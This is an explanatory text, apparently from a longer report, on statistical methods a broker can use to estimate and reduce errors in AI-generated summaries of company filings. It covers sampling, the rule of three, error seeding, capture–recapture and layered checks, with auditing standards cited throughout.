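The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognize every error in the sample. If they find only a share r of the errors they read, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/n to 3/(r × n). If reviewers miss 30% of errors and find none in 3,000 claims, the limit is 0.14% instead of 0.1%. The PCAOB calls this kind of problem nonsampling risk and warns that an auditor may examine every item and still fail to detect a material misstatement.

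How the broker draws the sample also matters. Reading 75 complete summaries is easier than finding 3,000 claims scattered across 500 filings, and it covers the same number of claims. But suppose the 40 errors come from eight misread tables, each causing five errors in a different summary. A random sample of 75 summaries would then have about a 27% chance of missing every error, compared with less than 0.2% for a random sample of 3,000 claims. IAASA similarly warns auditors about choosing blocks of neighboring items, because these tend to resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere.

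The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025) allows auditors to treat an error in a sample as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", after further work has made them highly certain that it does not represent the rest. By this standard, the broker would need strong evidence to dismiss an error as the result of one oddly formatted filing. The standard also suggests looking for a feature that several errors share and extending the tests to every item with that feature. For the broker, this could mean checking all the figures from tables with the same unusual heading.

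### The four errors that the checker missed

The checker flagged 1,034 claims, including 36 errors. That leaves four errors among 18,966 unflagged claims, although the broker doesn't know this. If a reviewer checks 300 of them at random, the chance of meeting at least one error is:

1 − (1 − 300/18,966)⁴ ≈ 6%

The sample of 300 claims will therefore contain no errors about 94% of the time. The best estimate would then be zero errors, but by the rule of three, the result would also be compatible with an error rate as high as 1%, or about 190 errors. If the reviewer finds one error, the best estimate is one in 300, or 63 errors in all the unflagged claims. Both estimates are far from the true count of four. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four, the reviewer would have to check about 10,000 claims, which takes 167 hours at a minute each.

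The flagged claims can't be used to estimate the error rate among unflagged claims. The US Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies, and its *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) tells auditors not to project results from items they chose for being risky onto items they did not test. About 3.5% of the flagged claims are wrong. Applying that rate to the unflagged claims would give 660 errors instead of four.

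### Sampling more where errors are likely

The broker can improve its chances by stratifying, which means dividing the claims into groups and sampling each separately. Suppose that 2,000 of the unflagged claims are calculations, comparisons or explanations, and that these contain three of the four remaining errors. The other 16,966 claims contain one. If the reviewer takes 200 claims from the risky group and 100 from the rest, the chance of meeting an error is:

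1 − (1 − 200/2,000)³ × (1 − 100/16,966) ≈ 28%

That is more than four times the chance with a simple random sample of the same size. To estimate the total, the broker projects each group separately and adds the results:

Total errors ≈ 2,000 × (errors found ÷ 200) + 16,966 × (errors found ÷ 100)

Stratifying works only if the broker has judged the risks correctly. If all four errors were in the supposedly safe group, the chance of finding one would fall to about 2%. Even a clean sample of 100 from that group supports only an upper limit of 3% on its error rate, which would allow about 500 errors among its 16,966 claims. Stratifying therefore helps the broker find errors more than it helps establish a low overall rate.

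Some claims may be too important to check only by sampling. The PCAOB expects auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, for example because an error in that item alone could exceed the tolerable amount. GAO describes an auditor who checks all inventory items worth more than $10 million, samples the others and combines the results. The broker could do the same by using blind entry for the 2,500 most important figures and sampling the other 17,500 claims.

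A program can also learn which inputs are likely to cause failures. The study of five-nines reliability (99.999% accuracy) tested three fairly small models on school math problems generated from templates with about 100,000 variations each. On one template, about 82% of one model's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers repeatedly ran small batches, noted which values appeared in the failures, and made those values more likely in the next batch. To correct for this uneven sampling, they weighted each failure by its normal probability divided by its probability in the sample.

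Suppose that claims from tables with unusual headings make up 10% of the broker's output but 50% of its sample. Each error in these claims counts as 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.2 errors, and each error in other claims counts as 0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 1.8. If a sample of 1,000 claims contains five errors, all from tables with unusual headings, the estimated error rate is 5 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1%.

In the most favorable case, Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer runs than with uniform sampling. They also showed that two models with more than 99.9% accuracy on the same template had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. But the method needs some observed failures to learn from, and the researchers set aside combinations of model and template where failures were too rare. They also knew the right answer to every problem. A broker could build templates from real tables by varying the units, the order of the years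 and the headings, but this would measure how often the model fails on those templates, not on the filings companies submit.

### Sampling in proportion to money

Auditors often sample so that larger amounts are more likely to be selected. In monetary unit sampling, every dollar in an account has the same chance of being selected, and the auditor examines the item that contains the selected dollar. A customer's unpaid bill of $3 million is therefore 1,000 times as likely to be selected as a bill of $3,000.

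The rule of three also applies to dollar amounts. If an auditor makes n selections and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on overstatement is about three times the total value divided by n. To rule out an overstatement of more than $10 million in unpaid bills totaling $300 million, the auditor needs 3 × 300 ÷ 10 = 90 selections with no errors.

This calculation assumes that no item is wrong by more than its listed amount. A bill listed at $1,000 can't be overstated by more than $1,000, but it can be understated by far more. GAO therefore recommends another method, classical variables sampling, if auditors expect such large understatements.

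Scale errors in summaries can cause exactly this problem. Suppose a summary gives Wexcombe's insurance recovery as $96,200 instead of $96.2 million. The table shows how likely a single draw is to select each of three figures, depending on whether the broker uses the amounts in the summary or those in the filing:

| Figure | Chance using the summary's amounts | Chance using the filing's amounts |
|---|---|---|
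| Revenue | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| Operating income | 10.7% | 10.5% |
| Insurance recovery | 0.002% | 1.8% |

The error makes the recovery look tiny, so it is very unlikely to be sampled. Sampling from the filing solves that problem and can also reveal omissions. The PCAOB notes that auditors can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, an auditor can start from shipping documents and look for the matching entries. The broker could likewise sample facts from each filing's list of one-off items and check whether the summary mentions them.

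A claim's dollar amount is still a poor guide to its importance in a summary. Revenue gets almost 90% of the selections, although the recovery does more to change a reader's view of Wexcombe's year. Growth rates and margins have no dollar value, and adding revenue to operating income counts some of the same money twice. The broker would do better to weight claims by the harm an error would cause, with high weights for one-off items and figures close to analysts' forecasts.

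### Correcting the checker's count

Could the broker use the checker's flags to estimate the error rate for the whole batch? The checker flags 5.17% of all claims, far more than the 0.2% that are wrong. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, describe how to correct such model-based estimates. Researchers have people label a small random sample, measure the model's average mistake there and subtract it from the result for the full dataset. For the broker, the formula is:

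Corrected error rate = share of all claims flagged − average of (flag − truth) in the sample

A flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, while the truth is 1 for a wrong claim and 0 for a correct one. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 random claims, 52 of which the checker has flagged. They find that two of the flagged claims are wrong and all the unflagged ones are correct. The checker's average mistake, flag minus truth, is (52 − 2) ÷ 1,000 = 5.0%. Subtracting this from the checker's flag rate of 5.17% gives a corrected error rate of 0.17%, which is close to the true rate.

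But the broker was lucky. If the sample had contained 45 false alarms instead of 50, the corrected rate would have been 0.67%, and with 55 it would have been an impossible −0.33%. Differences of this size are normal in a sample of 1,000. The corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, about five times the 0.14 points from simply dividing the number of errors in the sample by 1,000.

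Ludwig and colleagues had much better results with a different problem. They asked several GPT models to identify the policy topics of bills in the US Congress and studied how the topics related to facts such as the sponsor's party. In each simulation, they drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250. The uncorrected estimates were often substantially biased. Correcting them with the human labels reliably removed the bias, and the corrected estimates were also more precise on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone.

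The correction helps when the model makes few mistakes compared with the variation in what it measures. Whether a bill concerns health varies a lot between bills, but whether a claim is wrong hardly varies, because almost all claims are right. For the broker, the correction improves precision only if the checker makes fewer mistakes than there are errors to count. A checker that misses four errors would have to raise no more than about 35 false alarms, instead of 998, for the correction to help. The broker can avoid this problem by having people check every flagged claim and a sample of the unflagged ones, so that false alarms no longer affect the estimate.

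In either case the human labels have to come from a random sample. In *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) examine whether researchers could do without one by comparing several models. Three checkers that each answer "right" or "wrong" produce eight possible patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent equations. The seven unknowns are the prevalence of errors and each checker's recall and false alarm rate. The equations therefore have a solution if each checker is better than chance and the checkers' mistakes are independent.

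The lecture then tests independence on the bills and on congressional speeches about immigration. When one model labeled the same texts with different prompts, the deviation from independence was three to six times the threshold for statistical significance for the bills, and eight to 20 times for the speeches. Dell and Rambachan conclude that independence is not a credible assumption for language models and that a random validation sample is still the cleanest approach. If no sample is available, assumptions about how strongly the mistakes are correlated can give a range for the result.

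### Planting known errors

Error seeding measures recall directly. The broker changes 50 correct claims into wrong ones, keeps a list of the changes and runs the checker. If the checker flags 45 of the 50, its estimated recall is 90%. The broker can then estimate the number of real errors from those that the checker found:

Total real errors ≈ real errors found ÷ recall = 36 ÷ 0.90 = 40

This suggests that four real errors remain. But the checker found 45 of only 50 planted errors, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 78% to 97%. About one real error would remain at 97% recall and about ten at 78%, so the broker can't tell whether it meets its limit of five. If the checker kept finding 90%, the broker would have to plant roughly 400 errors to be 95% confident that recall is at least 87.5%. This is practical for an automatic checker, since a program can create the errors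 and count the flags.

The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, but they are often easier. For example, many of the figures that Panda altered were recognizable by their format. Designers also tend to plant errors that are simple to create, such as changed digits, rather than misleading explanations. If the broker's real errors were as hard to find as the near misses in FinGround's test (71.4% recall), the 36 it found would imply about 50 in total, leaving 14 undetected instead of four.

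Suppose half of the 50 planted errors are wrong numbers, all of which the checker finds, and half are faulty explanations, of which it finds 20. Overall recall is 90%. If faulty explanations make up 80% of the real errors, the relevant figure is:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 80% = 84%

That is below the 87.5% the broker needs. The broker could make the test more realistic by planting errors that its model has made before. But it knows only about the errors that somebody noticed, so its collection will lack the kinds that everyone overlooks.

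Seeding is harder to use with human reviewers. Adding 50 planted errors to the 1,034 flagged claims would raise the share of wrong claims from 3.5% to about 8%. People find a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so the test may overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary weeks. The broker must also remove every planted error before publication, because any left in would become silent errors.

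### Comparing what two reviewers find

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for errors and doesn't require planting any. Suppose two reviewers independently read all 20,000 claims. One finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 30, which suggests a recall of two-thirds. If the second reviewer's 24 errors are two-thirds of the total, the total is 36:

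Total errors ≈ (30 × 24) ÷ 20 = 36

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 20 = 34 different errors, so about two seem to remain. Allowing only for chance, the 95% range for the total is roughly 34 to 39 errors, and the broker would appear to have met its target.

But the batch contains 40 errors, so six remain and the broker has missed its target. The method failed because some errors were easier for both reviewers to notice. If the reviewers had been independent, the expected overlap would have been 18 errors, and the formula would have given the correct total of 40. The actual overlap was only two errors higher, but that was enough for the formula to miss four of the six remaining errors. The extra overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24 between the reviewers' misses, close to the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between models.

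The estimate can be much further off. If the summaries also contained ten misleading omissions that neither reviewer was looking for, the estimate would still be 36. The formula can also give too high a total if one reviewer concentrates on numbers and the other on explanations, because they would find few of the same errors.

The broker could reduce the number of errors that both reviewers miss by pairing a person with a program instead of using two people with the same training. The person would have to work without seeing the program's flags, because following them would increase the overlap and make the estimate of remaining errors too low. Capture–recapture is slow, since two complete readings take 667 hours. It is most useful as a warning, because a high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, while a low one may only mean that both reviewers missed the same errors.

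### Adding up the layers

A broker can combine several imperfect checks. The PCAOB gives auditors a simple model for doing this:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR (audit risk) is the chance that a significant misstatement remains after the whole audit. IR (inherent risk) is the chance that a misstatement of this kind arises if there are no controls, and CR (control risk) is the chance that the company's controls fail to catch it. AP is the chance that the auditor misses it in broader analysis, and TD is the chance that the auditor misses it in detailed tests. An auditor who accepts an AR of 5% and puts IR at 100%, CR at 50% and AP at 30% can allow a TD of about 33%, since 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.3) is about 0.33.

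For the broker, the equivalent calculation starts with 40 errors. The first checker misses 10%, which leaves four. If a second check has 80% recall and its misses are independent of the first checker's, it leaves an average of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 errors. If it overlooks the same things as the first checker, all four remain. A correlation of 0.25 gives a result in between:

40 × (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.25 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.80)) = 2.0

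The same second check can therefore leave 0.8, two or four errors, and the broker can't tell which to expect from the check's overall recall of 80%. The broker needs to know what share of the first checker's missed errors the second check would catch, and can estimate this with error seeding. The first checker missed five of the 50 planted errors, so the broker can run the second check on those five. If it catches four, its estimated recall on them is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%. The broker would have to plant about 500 errors to have about 50 missed ones for this test.

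### Hours and the cost of a missed error

The first checker's 36 correct flags protect customers only if reviewers confirm them. The table below compares five designs, assuming that each reviewer spends a minute per claim and misses 30% of the errors. The second checker reads only the claims the first didn't flag. Like the first, it wrongly flags 5% of correct claims. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.25 between the two checkers' misses and between the two reviewers' misses.

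| Design | Reviewer hours | Errors left, independent misses | Errors left, correlated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker, one reviewer for each flag | 17 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| One checker, two reviewers for each flag | 34 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| Two checkers, two reviewers for each flag | 66 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| One reviewer for every claim | 333 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Two reviewers for every claim | 667 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

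One reviewer who reads everything leaves more errors than two reviewers who read only the flagged claims, and takes ten times as long. In the cheapest design, the checker flagged most of the remaining errors but the reviewer accepted them, so a second reviewer helps more than a second checker would. Only the designs with two checkers or two complete readings meet the limit of five, and only if the misses are independent.

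How much the broker should spend depends on what a missed error costs. Suppose reviewers cost $100 an hour and a quarter of the errors are material. If misses are independent, adding a second reviewer for each flag costs about $900 per material error prevented. Adding the second checker costs about $4,400 per material error prevented, or about $7,400 if misses are correlated. Replacing that design with two complete readings costs about $330,000 per additional material error prevented if misses are independent. A broker that expects to pay $50,000 in compensation for a typical material error should therefore add the second reviewer and the second checker, but not switch to two complete readings. These figures do not cover omissions.

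Proving that the chosen design works would take longer than running it. To be 95% confident that no more than five errors remain in the finished batch, the broker would have to check a random sample of about 7,900 claims and find no errors. This is fewer than the 12,000 needed to prove such a low rate for the model in general, because the sample covers a large part of the batch. Checking the sample would take 131 hours, about twice as long as the review with two checkers. Even if only four errors remained, the sample would have an 86% chance of containing at least one, which would make the test inconclusive.

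Spreading the checks over time reduces the work in each quarter. A broker that samples 300 claims each quarter will have 3,000 after two and a half years and, if it finds no errors, can set an upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate. But it can combine the samples only if the error rate stays the same throughout, and few brokers will keep the same model for that long.
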